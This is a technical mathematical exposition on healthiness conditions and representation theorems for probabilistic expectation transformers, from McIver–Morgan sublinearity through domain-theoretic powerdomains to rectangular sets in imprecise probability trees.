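Write x ⊖ y for truncated subtraction, which is x − y or 0, whichever is larger. A transformer T acts on bounded non-negative random variables. It satisfies McIver–Morgan sublinearity if, for all such f and g and all non-negative numbers a, b and c,

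T(a·f + b·g ⊖ c) ≥ a·T(f) + b·T(g) ⊖ c,

where the truncated subtraction comes last on each side.

Every program in the relational model satisfies this. Under any subdistribution p, subtracting c from a quantity at each final state lowers its expected value by at most c, and truncation can only raise it. So the expected value of a·f + b·g ⊖ c under p is at least a·E_p(f) + b·E_p(g) − c. For every p in the program's set, this is at least a·T(f) + b·T(g) − c, because T takes the minimum over that set. Since the bound holds for every p in the set, it also holds for the minimum.

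Monotonicity and scaling both follow from this inequality. If f ≤ g, then g − f is non-negative, so T(g) = T(f + (g − f)) ≥ T(f) + T(g − f) ≥ T(f). For scaling, setting b = c = 0 gives T(a·f) ≥ a·T(f). When a is positive, applying the same inequality to a·f with the factor 1/a gives T(f) ≥ T(a·f)/a, so T(a·f) = a·T(f).

Feasibility means that the guaranteed value of a random variable never exceeds its largest value. Meinicke and Hayes (2006) derive it in two steps in *Algebraic Reasoning for Probabilistic Action Systems and While-Loops*. Since 2 × 0 = 0, the condition gives T(0) ≥ 2·T(0), so T(0) = 0. Let c be the largest value of f. Then f ⊖ c is 0 everywhere, and 0 = T(f ⊖ c) ≥ T(f) ⊖ c, so T(f) ≤ c.

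Meinicke and Hayes also consider transformers with infinite values, for which T(0) may be infinite. At a state where it is, the program is called a "miracle". Its set of distributions is empty, so it meets every specification. They use miracles to model guards, which are tests that stop a program from continuing when a condition fails. A verifier who allows miracles has the same problem as one with an empty credal set, since any bound on harm then holds only because there is no distribution to violate it.

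For events the condition gives a rule for combining guarantees. The indicator of "E and F" is [E] + [F] ⊖ 1, so

T([E and F]) ≥ T([E]) + T([F]) − 1.

If a program avoids leaking data with probability at least 0.97 and finishes on time with probability at least 0.95, it does both with probability at least 0.92. For programs without randomness, these guaranteed probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the bound becomes Dijkstra's conjunctivity, by which a program certain to achieve each of two goals is certain to achieve both.

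Monotonicity, scaling and feasibility are not enough on their own. Let T(f) be the median of f(A), f(B) and f(C). T obeys all three rules, but it gives the value 1 to each of the events "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C". No program could be certain to achieve all three events, because no outcome belongs to all of them. T also violates the rule for events, which requires T([x = B]) to be at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the median of 0, 1 and 0 is 0. T does describe a game in which a friendly player first picks two of the outcomes and an adversary then picks one of those two. The condition characterises programs with demonic choice, and it can fail when angelic choice is added.

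### A clash of names

Setting c = 0 and a = b = 1 gives T(f + g) ≥ T(f) + T(g). In standard mathematics this makes T superlinear, as lower expectations should be, while upper expectations are sublinear. McIver and Morgan instead call T sublinear, because the combination of the separate guarantees lies below the guarantee for the combined quantity. Cock (2014), in *Expectation Transformers*, also uses "sublinear" for demonic programs and "superlinear" for angelic ones. An upper expectation of harm is therefore called superlinear in much of the program literature and sublinear almost everywhere else.

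Cock's explanation of the word contains an error. In his example, an unpredictable step leads to one of two states. From one, the program ends in b with probability 0.7 and in c with probability 0.3. From the other, it ends in each with probability 0.5. The correct transformer is the smaller of 0.7·f(b) + 0.3·f(c) and 0.5·f(b) + 0.5·f(c). The explanatory text instead gives 0.5·f(b) + 0.3·f(c), which is only a lower bound because its weights are the lower probabilities of b and c. For the constant f = 1, this formula gives 0.8, although the program is certain to finish and the guaranteed value is 1.

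*A Minkowski type duality mediating between state and predicate transformer semantics* (Keimel, Rosenbusch and Streicher, 2008) returns to the standard vocabulary and splits the condition into two parts. T must be superlinear, and adding a constant t to a benefit must raise its guaranteed value by at most t, or by exactly t if the program always finishes.

### The representation theorem

Morgan, McIver and Seidel (1996), in *Probabilistic Predicate Transformers*, characterise the transformers of real programs by conditions of this kind. On a finite state space, a transformer T satisfies McIver–Morgan sublinearity if and only if there is a program in the relational model, with a set R(s) for each initial state s, such that

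T(f)(s) = minimum of E_p(f) over all p in R(s).

The relational model was published in 1997 but was in use before then. In 1995, *Probabilistic predicate transformers*, by Morgan, McIver and colleagues, linked it to Claire Jones's predicate-based semantics.

*Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic* (Ying, 2003) describes the original proof as combining a topological argument with several lemmas from linear programming. A proof of that type can start by fixing an initial state s and writing G(f) for T(f)(s). Let Q be the set of all subdistributions p with E_p(f) ≥ G(f) for every f. Each of these bounds defines a closed, convex and upward-closed set, so Q has all three properties. The remaining step is to find, for any given f₀, a p in Q with E_p(f₀) = G(f₀).

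Start with finitely many of the bounds, for functions f₁, …, f_k, and add the requirement E_p(f₀) ≤ G(f₀). By linear programming duality, if no subdistribution meets all of these, then some combination of them is contradictory. That is, there are non-negative multipliers λ₁, …, λ_k, μ and c with

λ₁·f₁ + … + λ_k·f_k ≤ μ·f₀ + c at every final state, and

λ₁·G(f₁) + … + λ_k·G(f_k) > μ·G(f₀) + c.

The condition on T excludes this. By the first line, λ₁·f₁ + … + λ_k·f_k ⊖ c is at most μ·f₀, so scaling, monotonicity and McIver–Morgan sublinearity give

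μ·G(f₀) ≥ G(λ₁·f₁ + … + λ_k·f_k ⊖ c) ≥ λ₁·G(f₁) + … + λ_k·G(f_k) − c,

which contradicts the second line. Here c is the multiplier for the limit that the probabilities add up to at most 1, which explains why the condition needs a subtraction at all.

So for any finite set of the bounds, some subdistribution meets them and the requirement on f₀. The subdistributions on a finite state space form a compact set, and closed subsets of a compact set have a common point whenever every finite collection of them does. Some p therefore meets all the bounds and satisfies E_p(f₀) = G(f₀). Uniqueness follows from separation, as it does for credal sets. The separating function must be non-negative because T acts only on non-negative functions, and upward closure ensures that it is.

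The construction recovers the set for "fair". The bound for the constant 1 makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the bounds for events give the square. The bound for f = [x = A] + 2[x = B] is 1 + b − c ≥ 1, so b ≥ c. Swapping B and C in f gives c ≥ b, so only the diagonal b = c of the square remains.

In this theorem, a "real" transformer is one that comes from the relational model, which is broader than the programming language. A program without loops makes finitely many choices between two options, so its sets have finitely many corners, but the theorem also covers sets with curved edges. For someone verifying harm bounds, any T that passes the test gives correct bounds for some possible system, but passing doesn't show that T describes the system being verified.

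### Infinite state spaces

McIver and Morgan extended the theory to infinite state spaces in *An introduction to probabilistic predicate transformers* (1996). Keimel and colleagues later proved the correspondence in full for any set of states, with no further structure required. They found the earlier results scattered over several publications.

The theorem then needs Scott continuity, meaning that the guaranteed values G(f_n) increase to G(f) whenever the functions f_n increase to f. Keimel and colleagues give a counterexample using an ultrafilter, which assigns a limit to every bounded function on the states in a consistent way. If G(f) is this limit, then G satisfies McIver–Morgan sublinearity. But like the limit superior, it gives 0 to each single state and 1 to all states together, so no subdistribution matches it.

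Their proof uses a separation argument instead of linear programming. Scale f₀ so that G(f₀) = 1, and let V be the set of all g with G(g) > 1. V is convex because G is superlinear, and it is open in the topology of pointwise convergence because G is Scott continuous. The line segment from f₀ to the constant 1 misses V, because G((1 − t)·f₀ + t) ≤ (1 − t)·G(f₀) + t = 1. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a linear functional ℓ that is at most 1 on the segment and greater than 1 on V. Since ℓ(1) ≤ 1, ℓ is the expected value under a subdistribution. Also, ℓ ≥ G, because if G(g) > r for some r > 0, then g/r lies in V, so ℓ(g) > r. Since f₀ is on the segment, ℓ(f₀) ≤ 1 = G(f₀), so ℓ(f₀) = G(f₀). If G(f₀) = 0, the same argument gives subdistributions with E_p(f₀) as small as desired, and compactness gives one with E_p(f₀) = 0.

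Every closed set of subdistributions is compact here, even with infinitely many states, because probability can be lost to non-termination in the limit. For example, the distributions that make the outcome n certain, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, converge at each state to the subdistribution that is 0 everywhere, which describes a program that never finishes. This causes a problem for a step such as "set x to any whole number". The step always finishes, but the smallest closed and upward-closed set that contains its outcomes is the set of all subdistributions, so the model would treat it as a program that might do anything. Its transformer, which maps f to its greatest lower bound, is not Scott-continuous, because the indicators of "x ≤ n" increase to the constant 1 but all have guaranteed value 0, whereas 1 has guaranteed value 1. McIver and Morgan avoid this by requiring demonic choices to be finite.

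Keimel and Plotkin obtain theorems of the same type when the states themselves form a directed-complete partial order, the basic structure of domain theory.

### Healthiness conditions in general

For a long time, researchers found and proved the healthiness condition for each kind of program separately. Hino, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Healthiness from Duality*, look for a common source of these conditions. Their leading example is a program with unpredictable choices and no probabilities, which is a relation between initial and final states. Its "may" transformer sends a goal to the set of initial states from which the program can reach the goal. Its "must" transformer sends the goal to the set of initial states from which every possible outcome meets it. A transformer arises in the "may" way exactly when it preserves "or", including infinite disjunctions, and in the "must" way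 exactly when it preserves "and". We can rebuild the program from its "may" transformer by making a final state y reachable from x exactly when the transformer sends the goal "end in y" to a set that contains x. Every goal is a disjunction of such single-state goals, so the transformer's values on them determine its values on all goals.

The general version uses a monad, a set of truth values and a modality. For present purposes, a monad is a rule that assigns to any set Y of final states the collection of possible behaviours over Y, such as its subsets or its subdistributions. The set of truth values might be {0, 1} or the interval from 0 to 1. The modality turns a behaviour over truth values into a single truth value, as "may", "must" and expected value do. Each behaviour over Y then gives a functional on the predicates over Y, and all these functionals preserve some algebraic structure.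 Hino and colleagues prove that if different behaviours always give different functionals, then different programs always have different transformers. If every structure-preserving functional comes from a behaviour, then every structure-preserving transformer comes from a program.

This explains why the proof of the 1996 theorem could fix one initial state and ignore the rest of the program. A transformer amounts to one functional for each initial state, so a representation theorem for functionals is also a healthiness theorem. Hino and colleagues apply their framework to probabilistic programs and to programs in which two players with opposed interests make choices. Each case still needs a representation theorem. For sets of subdistributions, this means showing that every functional with the right properties is a minimum of expected values, which takes a separation or linear programming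 argument.

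## How does the correspondence work for domains and topological spaces?

So far, the final states have been separate items, and a run either ended in one of them or never ended. Many systems instead produce output step by step, and an observer sees only part of it at any time. Domain theory, which Dana Scott began around 1970 to give meaning to recursive programs, orders these partial results by how much information they contain. The correspondence between convex sets and functionals has to be compatible with this order.

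### Partial results and their limits

Suppose a log is written with two letters, s for a safe step and a for an alarm. One log lies below another if the second begins with the first, so the empty log is at the bottom. The recursive program "write s, then start again" produces a log x that satisfies x = sx. Starting with the empty log and repeatedly putting s in front gives s, ss, sss and so on. The infinite log sss… is their least upper bound and solves the equation.

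A non-empty set is directed if any two members have an upper bound in the set. A directed-complete partial order, or dcpo, is one in which every directed set has a least upper bound. A function between dcpos is Scott-continuous if it preserves the order and the least upper bounds of directed sets.

The number of alarms in a log is Scott-continuous if we allow the value infinity, because its value on an infinite log is the limit of its values on the log's finite beginnings. A function that is 1 on sss… and 0 on every other log is not Scott-continuous, because it stays at 0 on s, ss, sss, … and jumps to 1 only in the limit. A continuous harm function can therefore count events that a finite log reveals, but it cannot penalise a system for never raising an alarm. A set is Scott-open if its indicator is Scott-continuous, so the logs that contain an alarm form an open set.

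An element x is way below y if every directed set whose least upper bound is at or above y has a member at or above x. For logs, the elements way below y are the finite beginnings of y. A domain is a dcpo in which the elements way below any y form a directed set with least upper bound y.

### Valuations

A valuation ν assigns a number from 0 to infinity to each open set. The empty set gets 0, larger sets never get smaller numbers, and

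ν(U ∪ V) + ν(U ∩ V) = ν(U) + ν(V).

We also require Scott continuity, which means that the value of a directed union is the least upper bound of the values of the sets in the union. A subprobability valuation gives the whole space at most 1.

Suppose that at each step a program writes s and continues with probability 0.9, and otherwise writes a and stops. After three steps, its valuation gives probability 0.1 to a, 0.09 to sa, 0.081 to ssa and 0.729 to the unfinished log sss. The probability of an alarm a so far is 0.271. The next step moves the 0.729 to ssss and sssa, which both lie above sss, so no open set loses probability. The valuations therefore increase, and their limit gives an alarm probability 1.

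The expected value of a continuous f is the integral of ν(f > t) over t from 0 to infinity, which uses ν only on open sets. In the example, the log has at least k letters with probability 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so its expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Since ν(U) is the expected value of the indicator of U, valuations correspond exactly to Scott-continuous linear functionals. For large classes of dcpos, valuations also correspond to ordinary measures that satisfy a regularity condition.

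### Cones without subtraction

We can add continuous harm functions and multiply them by non-negative numbers, but subtracting one from another may not give a continuous function. For example, the indicator of an alarm is continuous, but 1 minus that indicator is not, because it falls from 1 to 0 when an alarm appears. We therefore can't use conjugacy, L(f) = −U(−f), to turn results about worst-case harm into results about guaranteed benefit.

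A cone is a set with addition and non-negative scaling that obey the usual vector-space laws, except that elements need not have negatives. A d-cone is a cone that is also a dcpo, with Scott-continuous operations. Continuous harm functions form a d-cone, and so do valuations. Subprobability valuations do not, because the sum of two may assign the whole space a mass greater than 1. They form a Kegelspitze (German for "tip of a cone"), which is a dcpo with a zero element and Scott-continuous mixtures. Keimel and Plotkin (2016) introduce Kegelspitzen in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* and, under a mild condition, embed each one in a d-cone to use theorems about cones.

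The Hahn–Banach proof for finitely many outcomes used differences x − g and negative multiples, which a cone lacks. The topology also differs, because the open sets of the extended half-line are the intervals (r, ∞], the empty set and the whole half-line, so continuity is a one-sided condition.

By Klaus Keimel's sandwich theorem, if q is continuous and superlinear, p is sublinear, and q ≤ p, then some continuous linear Λ satisfies q ≤ Λ ≤ p. In a vector space, p would be enough, because any linear functional below p lies above −p(−x). In a cone, −x may not exist, so we have to supply the lower bound q separately. Goubault-Larrecq (2025) stresses in *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* that p need not be continuous or even monotone.

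A separation theorem follows. Let A be a non-empty convex set and U a convex open set that does not meet it. We can add to A everything below its members, since U contains everything above its own members and the two sets stay disjoint. Now define

q(x) = least upper bound of all r > 0 with x/r in U,

p(x) = greatest lower bound of all r > 0 with x/r in A.

Because U and A are convex, q is superlinear and p is sublinear. If x/r is in U and x/t is in A, then t > r, because otherwise x/t would lie above x/r and so belong to U, which is disjoint from A. Hence q ≤ p, and the sandwich theorem gives a continuous linear functional that is at most 1 on A and greater than 1 on U.

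### Three ways to order a set of valuations

Suppose an adversary chooses between two programs. Program A ends safely with probability 0.9 and ends in harm with probability 0.1. Program B ends safely with probability 0.6 and otherwise hangs. The state "hung" lies below both "safe" and "harm", because a run that has not finished could still end either way. The valuation of B therefore lies below that of A.

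A powerdomain is a dcpo whose elements are sets of possible results, and there are three standard kinds:

- The lower powerdomain consists of the non-empty closed convex sets. Closed sets contain everything below their members, so the choice between A and B becomes the same set as A alone.
- The upper powerdomain uses non-empty compact convex sets that are saturated, meaning that they contain everything above their members. Here the choice becomes the same set as B alone.
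- The convex powerdomain uses convex lenses, which are non-empty intersections of a closed convex set and a compact saturated convex set. The choice becomes the set of all valuations between B and A.

The lower powerdomain gives the largest expected value, 0.9·f(safe) + 0.1·f(harm), so the probability of harm is at most 0.1. The upper powerdomain gives the smallest, 0.6·f(safe) + 0.4·f(hung), so the probability of safety is at least 0.6. But, like the upward-closed sets of the relational model, the upper powerdomain's set includes results that neither program can produce, such as harm with probability 0.4. The names are confusing, because the upper expectation of harm is the largest expected value and so comes from the lower powerdomain.

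The sets are convex because of an algebraic law. Write x ∪ y for the adversary's choice, and x +ₜ y for x with probability t and y otherwise. Keimel and Plotkin require

x +ₜ (y ∪ z) = (x +ₜ y) ∪ (x +ₜ z).

Mixing x ∪ y with itself gives x ∪ y again. Expanding that mixture gives x ∪ (x +ₜ y) ∪ (y +ₜ x) ∪ y, so the choice between x and y already includes their mixtures.

The reverse law, x ∪ (y +ₜ z) = (x ∪ y) +ₜ (x ∪ z), would let the adversary choose after the coin lands. Choosing between two copies of a fair coin flip between y and z should be equivalent to a single flip. Under the reverse law, it would give y with probability 1/4, z with probability 1/4, and the adversary's choice of y or z with probability 1/2. Keimel and Plotkin prove that adding this law to the usual ones removes all quantitative content, so that a probability of 0.1 can't be distinguished from one of 0.9.

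### The exact representations

For each powerdomain, Keimel and Plotkin identify exactly which functionals on the continuous harm functions come from sets in that powerdomain. All the functionals in the table are Scott-continuous, and the sets consist of subprobability valuations.

| Sets | Functional | Conditions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed convex | F(f) = largest expected value | sublinear, F(1) ≤ 1 | any domain |
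| Compact saturated convex | F(f) = smallest expected value | superlinear, F(f + 1) ≤ F(f) + 1 | any domain |
| Convex lenses | interval from F⁻(f) to F⁺(f), the smallest and largest expected values | F⁻ superlinear, F⁺ sublinear, medial, F⁺(1) ≤ 1 | coherent domains |

"Largest" here means the least upper bound, which a closed set may not attain. The second row extends the 1996 theorem for finite state spaces to domains.

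To see that the conditions in the first row are enough, take a function b and a number r with 0 < r < F(b). The functions f with F(f) > 1 form an open set containing b/r. This set need not be convex, but the cone of functions on a domain is locally convex, so the set contains a convex open set V around b/r. The functional q built from V, as in the separation argument, lies below F. The sandwich theorem then gives a linear G with q ≤ G ≤ F, so G(b) > r. Also G(1) ≤ F(1) ≤ 1, so G comes from a subprobability valuation. Letting r approach F(b) shows that F is the upper expectation of the valuations below it.

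Superlinear functionals need the stronger condition on constants. For two outcomes x and y, let F(f) be the smaller of 2·f(x) and f(y). F is superlinear and F(1) = 1. But if f is 0 at x and 1 at y, then F(f) = 0 and F(f + 1) = 2. F is a minimum over a set that includes a valuation of total mass 2, which no program could produce.

The stronger condition makes a short proof possible. Given b, define

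p(h) = greatest lower bound of t·F(b) + u over all t, u ≥ 0 with h ≤ t·b + u.

The value p(h) is the best upper bound we can certify on the expected value of h when the expected value of b is at most F(b) and the total mass is at most 1. A certificate is a pair of numbers t, u ≥ 0 with h ≤ t·b + u, and it gives the bound t·F(b) + u. Certificates can be added and scaled, so p is sublinear. The conditions on F give F(h) ≤ t·F(b) + u for every certificate, so F ≤ p. The sandwich theorem then gives a continuous linear G with F ≤ G ≤ p, so G(b) = F(b) and G(1) ≤ 1. The theorem doesn't require p to be continuous, and it may not be.

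For the converse, the sets must be compact. A least upper bound of continuous functionals is always continuous, but a greatest lower bound over a non-compact set may not be. For example, it is not continuous for the program that can set x to any whole number.

### The medial condition

The interval-valued functional for a lens must satisfy

F⁻(f + g) ≤ F⁻(f) + F⁺(g) ≤ F⁺(f + g).

Both inequalities hold when F⁻ and F⁺ give the smallest and largest expected values over a single set of valuations. For any valuation μ in the set, F⁻(f + g) ≤ E_μ(f) + E_μ(g) ≤ E_μ(f) + F⁺(g), and taking the smallest value of E_μ(f) gives the first inequality. The second follows in the same way.

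The condition rules out pairs of functionals that make sense separately but not together. For example, let F⁻(f) = f(safe), and let F⁺(f) be the larger of f(safe) and f(harm). F⁻ guarantees safety with probability 1, while F⁺ allows harm with probability 1. If f and g are the indicators of "safe" and "harm", the middle term is 2 and the right-hand side is 1, so the condition fails.

If subtraction is available and both functionals keep constants unchanged, we can choose g = c − f for a constant c. The two outer terms then both equal c, so F⁺(c − f) = c − F⁻(f), which is conjugacy. The medial condition thus takes the place of conjugacy in cones. Walley included the condition among the properties of coherent previsions, and Keimel and Plotkin illustrate it for functions of one variable. If the graph of a convex function lies above that of a concave function, the condition means that every line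 segment from the lower curve to the upper one stays between the curves.

### Which result needs coherence

A domain is coherent if any two compact saturated sets have a compact intersection. Suppose infinitely many explanations c₁, c₂, c₃, … each lie above two observations a and b. The set of elements above a and the set of elements above b are compact, but their intersection is the set of explanations. This set is infinite and each explanation forms an open set by itself, so the intersection is not compact and the domain is not coherent.

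The proof for lenses has to build a new superlinear functional from two others and show that it is continuous. This requires the way-below relation on harm functions to be additive: if f′ is way below f and g′ is way below g, then f′ + g′ is way below f + g. Additivity holds exactly when the domain is coherent. To see it fail in the example, let f and g be the indicators of "above a" and "above b". Then 0.9·f is way below f and 0.9·g is way below g, but 0.9·f + 0.9·g is not way below f + g. The sum f + g is 2 at every explanation, and the functions that are 2 at c₁, …, cₙ and 1 everywhere else increase to it. Each of these functions is still 1 at the remaining explanations, where 0.9·f + 0.9·g is 1.8.

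Keimel and Plotkin state the theorem for compact saturated sets without coherence, but their proof relies on the same additivity. Their earlier version, in *Predicate Transformers for Extended Probability and Nondeterminism*, allows valuations of any total mass and assumes coherence. Goubault-Larrecq shows that on any topological space a functional of this kind is a minimum over a compact saturated set, so the theorem still holds for every domain. To prove compactness, he considers all monotone linear functionals above F, continuous or not. The set of these functionals is compact because it is defined by inequalities between values. If a family of basic open sets had no finite subfamily covering the continuous functionals above F, compactness would give a functional α above F outside every set in the family. The sandwich theorem would then give a continuous linear functional between F and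 α, which would also lie outside every set in the family.

### From functionals to programs

A state transformer is a Scott-continuous map that sends each initial state to a set in one of the powerdomains over the final states. Like the expectation transformers above, the corresponding predicate transformer T consists of one functional for each initial state x, and T(g)(x) is the value of that functional at g. The conditions in the first two rows of the table therefore apply unchanged as healthiness conditions on T. For lenses, T acts on interval-valued functions, using the lower ends of the intervals to compute the smallest expected value and the upper ends to compute the largest. It must preserve inclusion between intervals and satisfy the conditions in the last row of the table.

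The initial states can form any dcpo. The final states must form a domain, which must also be coherent for lenses. Keimel and Plotkin prove that each correspondence is one-to-one and preserves the order, mixtures and the adversary's choice. Successive approximations to a loop therefore have matching limits on both sides of the correspondence. If a program analyser produces a sublinear, Scott-continuous T with T(1) ≤ 1, then T corresponds to a closed convex set of results for each initial state x. If the harm function h is also Scott-continuous, T(h)(x) ≤ c means that expected harm is at most c over that set.

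### Beyond domains

Goubault-Larrecq works with general topological spaces. The harm functions are now the lower semicontinuous functions into [0, ∞], which are the continuous functions when [0, ∞] has its one-sided topology. He calls a positively homogeneous, Scott-continuous functional on them a prevision. Sublinear previsions correspond to upper expectations and superlinear previsions to lower expectations, while previsions with neither property can describe games between a controller and an adversary.

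One map sends a set of valuations to its largest or smallest expected values. A map in the other direction sends a sublinear prevision to the set of all linear previsions below it, and a superlinear one to the set of all those above it. Going from a prevision to a set and back returns the original prevision under conditions that depend on the case. In the superlinear case, the space can be any topological space. In the sublinear case, with subprobability valuations, it is enough that the cone of harm functions is locally convex, which holds for all locally compact spaces and all Polish spaces. For lenses, it is enough that the space is locally compact and coherent, although it must also be compact if the total probability has to be exactly 1.

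Going from a set to its prevision and back may enlarge the set by adding missing mixtures. To show that this adds nothing to a closed convex set E, we separate any valuation ν outside E from E by a continuous linear functional on valuations. But a prevision records only the expected values of harm functions, so the separating functional must itself be the expected value of some harm function. The Schröder–Simpson theorem guarantees this, since it states that every continuous linear functional on valuations, in the topology that expected values define, has the form μ ↦ E_μ(h) for a continuous harm function h. The expected value of h then separates ν from E, just as the expected value of a random variable separated a distribution from a credal set in the finite case. Under suitable topological assumptions, the convex sets and the previsions are therefore isomorphic.

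The map from previsions to sets must also be continuous. In the sublinear case, Goubault-Larrecq proves this with von Neumann's minimax theorem. The proof shows that a single member of the set gives each of the functions h₁, …, hₘ an expected value above 1 exactly when F(α₁·h₁ + … + αₘ·hₘ) > 1 for all non-negative weights α₁, …, αₘ that add up to 1.

In the original three-outcome system, P(minor) can exceed 0.28 and P(severe) can exceed 0.045, but not both at once. If we divide the indicators of "minor" and "severe" by these thresholds and average them with weights proportional to the thresholds, we get the indicator of "minor or severe" divided by 0.325. Its upper expectation is 0.32/0.325, which is less than 1, so this single value of the functional rules out exceeding both thresholds at once.

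### A wrong proof and its repair

The proof of Lemma 3.4 in the original 2017 version of Goubault-Larrecq's paper was wrong. According to the lemma, if F is a sublinear prevision and F(b) > r, then some linear G ≤ F has G(b) > r. If F is normalised, meaning that F(f + 1) = F(f) + 1, then G must be too. The paper assumed only that the cone of harm functions was locally convex.

That assumption is enough for valuations of any mass and for subprobability valuations. When total probability must be exactly 1, a difficulty arises in the sublinear case. A superlinear F lies below G, so F(1) = 1 implies G(1) ≥ 1. A sublinear F lies above G, so F(1) = 1 implies only that G(1) ≤ 1, and the total probability may be less than 1.

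The revised proof makes the convex open set V also contain every constant greater than 1, while keeping F above 1 on all of V. The functional q built from V then has q(1) ≥ 1, which forces G(1) = 1. On a compact space, we can start with a convex open set U around b/r on which F > 1, and let V contain every function that is at least

c·t + (1 − t)·k, with c > 1, t between 0 and 1, and k in U.

Since F is normalised, its value on such a function is at least c·t + (1 − t)·F(k), which is greater than 1. V is open because the space is compact. On the whole numbers, which are not compact, the indicators of "at most n" increase to the constant 1, but each is 0 above n, so the functions that are everywhere above a positive constant do not form an open set.

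The revised lemma for total probability 1 covers three kinds of space:

- compact spaces whose cone of harm functions is locally convex;
- spaces whose cone of harm functions meets stronger convexity and compactness conditions, which include all locally compact spaces;
- spaces that are countable intersections of open sets inside a locally compact sober space, where sobriety is a mild separation property. This kind includes all Polish spaces and all domains.

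For the last kind, the proof finds a valuation on the larger space that gives probability 1 to each of the open sets, then shows that it is supported on their intersection.

Goubault-Larrecq knows of no counterexample to the original lemma, so the extra assumptions may be unnecessary. He also checked the literature and found no paper that seems to be affected. Keimel and Plotkin's representations are for subprobability valuations on domains, where the original assumption was enough.

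## When can a multi-step bound be computed one step at a time?

The backward rules for programs compute a worst case one statement at a time. They are exact because the adversary makes a fresh choice whenever a demonic statement runs. In other systems the uncertainty can persist, as when a component has a single unknown failure rate for its whole life. A verifier who works backwards through such a system still gets a valid bound, but it may be far above the true worst case.

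### Event trees

The possible histories of a system form a tree. De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, call each node a situation. A situation records everything that has happened so far, and a complete history is a path from the root to an end of the tree. Each situation s before the end has a credal set C_s for the next result, based on the evidence. The upper expectation U_s of C_s covers only that step.

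A harm function h gives a number to each complete history. To combine the one-step sets, set V(s) = h(s) when s is a complete history, and otherwise

V(s) = maximum over p in C_s of [ sum over all next results w of p(w) × V(sw) ],

where sw is the situation that follows s when the result is w. V(s) is the conditional upper expectation of h in situation s, and its value at the root is the bound for the whole process.

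A cut is a set of situations that every path passes through exactly once. "After the first toss" and "at the first heads or after two tosses, whichever comes first" are both cuts. If we replace h by the values of V on a cut and run the recursion from there, the value at the root does not change. This is the law of iterated upper expectations, which Shafer and Vovk proved for their gambling prices.

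Working one step at a time can greatly reduce the computation. Before each coin toss, the situation is the sequence of results so far, so twenty tosses have 1,048,575 possible situations. If the bias can take either of two extreme values in each situation, there are 2 to the power 1,048,575 ways to assign the biases, but the recursion compares two numbers per situation. If harm depends only on the number of heads, 210 situations are enough. De Cooman and Hermans trace this type of calculation back to Christiaan Huygens, who drew the first probability tree.

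A verifier can prove a bound without computing V. It is enough to find a function W that is at least h in every final situation and satisfies W(s) ≥ U_s(W) in every other situation s, where U_s applies to the values of W one step later. The value of W at the root is then a valid bound, as with a superinvariant for a loop.

### The rectangular set

We can build a distribution over complete histories by choosing one distribution p_s from C_s for every situation s, where no choice restricts any other, and multiplying the chosen probabilities along each path. The set R of all distributions built this way is called the rectangular set, by analogy with a geometric rectangle, which contains every permitted x paired with every permitted y.

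The value of the recursion at the root is exactly the worst-case expected harm over R. To prove this, take any choice of distributions and let E(s) be the expected harm from situation s onwards. If E(sw) ≤ V(sw) for every next result w, then

E(s) = sum of p_s(w) × E(sw) ≤ sum of p_s(w) × V(sw) ≤ V(s).

Since E = V at the ends, E ≤ V everywhere. Both inequalities become equalities if each p_s attains the maximum in the recursion. We can choose such p_s because the sets C_s are closed and the choice in one situation does not restrict the choice in another.

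Let D be any set of distributions over histories whose one-step distributions all lie in the sets C_s. D is a subset of R, so the recursion gives an upper bound on the worst case over D. R is closed, and it is convex because a mixture of two of its members has, in any situation, a one-step distribution that is a mixture of theirs and so belongs to C_s. By the correspondence theorem, R is the only closed convex set with its upper expectation. If D is closed and convex, the bound is therefore exact for every harm function only if D = R.

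For processes that never end, *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (2020) defines the global upper expectation as the least upper bound over all trees of single distributions that fit the one-step sets. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) instead defines it using a gambler's capital and proves that this version satisfies the law of iterated upper expectations. The tree-based value never exceeds the gambler-based value, and *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) concludes that the definitions agree in practice.

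### A coin tossed twice

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone tosses it twice, and harm occurs if the two results differ.

If p is the same for both tosses, the probability of harm is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. The recursion gives 0.9 instead. Whether the first toss lands heads or tails, the largest probability that the second toss differs from it is 0.9, so V is 0.9 after either result and also at the root.

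The value 0.9 is correct if the bias can change in response to the first result. If the bias can change but not in response to that result, the worst choice is 0.9 for one toss and 0.1 for the other, which gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to compute worst cases of this second kind. The recursion must run over probability distributions for the current state, because an adversary that chooses before seeing the state knows only its distribution.

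Suppose a safety standard permits a probability of harm of at most 0.6. The system meets the standard if the bias is fixed, but a verifier who uses the recursion will reject it. Any system that passes the recursive check meets the standard whether or not the bias is fixed. A verifier who assumes a fixed bias takes a greater risk, because the true probability could be 0.9 if something in the environment reacts to the first toss.

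The recursion is exact whenever one member of the set is worst in every situation. For example, if harm means getting at least one heads, p = 0.9 is always the worst bias, and both calculations give 0.99. If harm means that the two tosses differ, a low bias is worst after heads and a high bias is worst after tails, so no fixed bias is worst in both situations.

### Time consistency

The fixed coin can also make decisions inconsistent over time. Suppose a firm accepts a risk if its worst-case probability is at most 0.6. It accepts the two-toss risk, which it rates at 0.5. After the first toss, it updates each possible bias separately. The bias of the second toss is still between 0.1 and 0.9, so the firm now rates the risk at 0.9, whichever way the coin fell. The firm has therefore accepted a risk that it is certain to want to drop after the first toss. This happens because a bias of 0.1 makes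 tails likely after heads but also makes heads unlikely on the first toss, and updating each bias separately ignores how unlikely that first result was.

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider studied this problem for the cautious decision-makers of Gilboa and Schmeidler. They introduced the word "rectangularity" for the property of a set of distributions that prevents such reversals. On general outcome spaces, Cohen calls a conditional upper expectation consistent if taking its upper expectation gives the original upper expectation. At most one conditional upper expectation is consistent, up to polar events. Under his assumption about disjoint supports, Cohen proves that consistency is equivalent to a pasting property, which means that the set contains every distribution made by following one of its members up to some time and switching to others afterwards.

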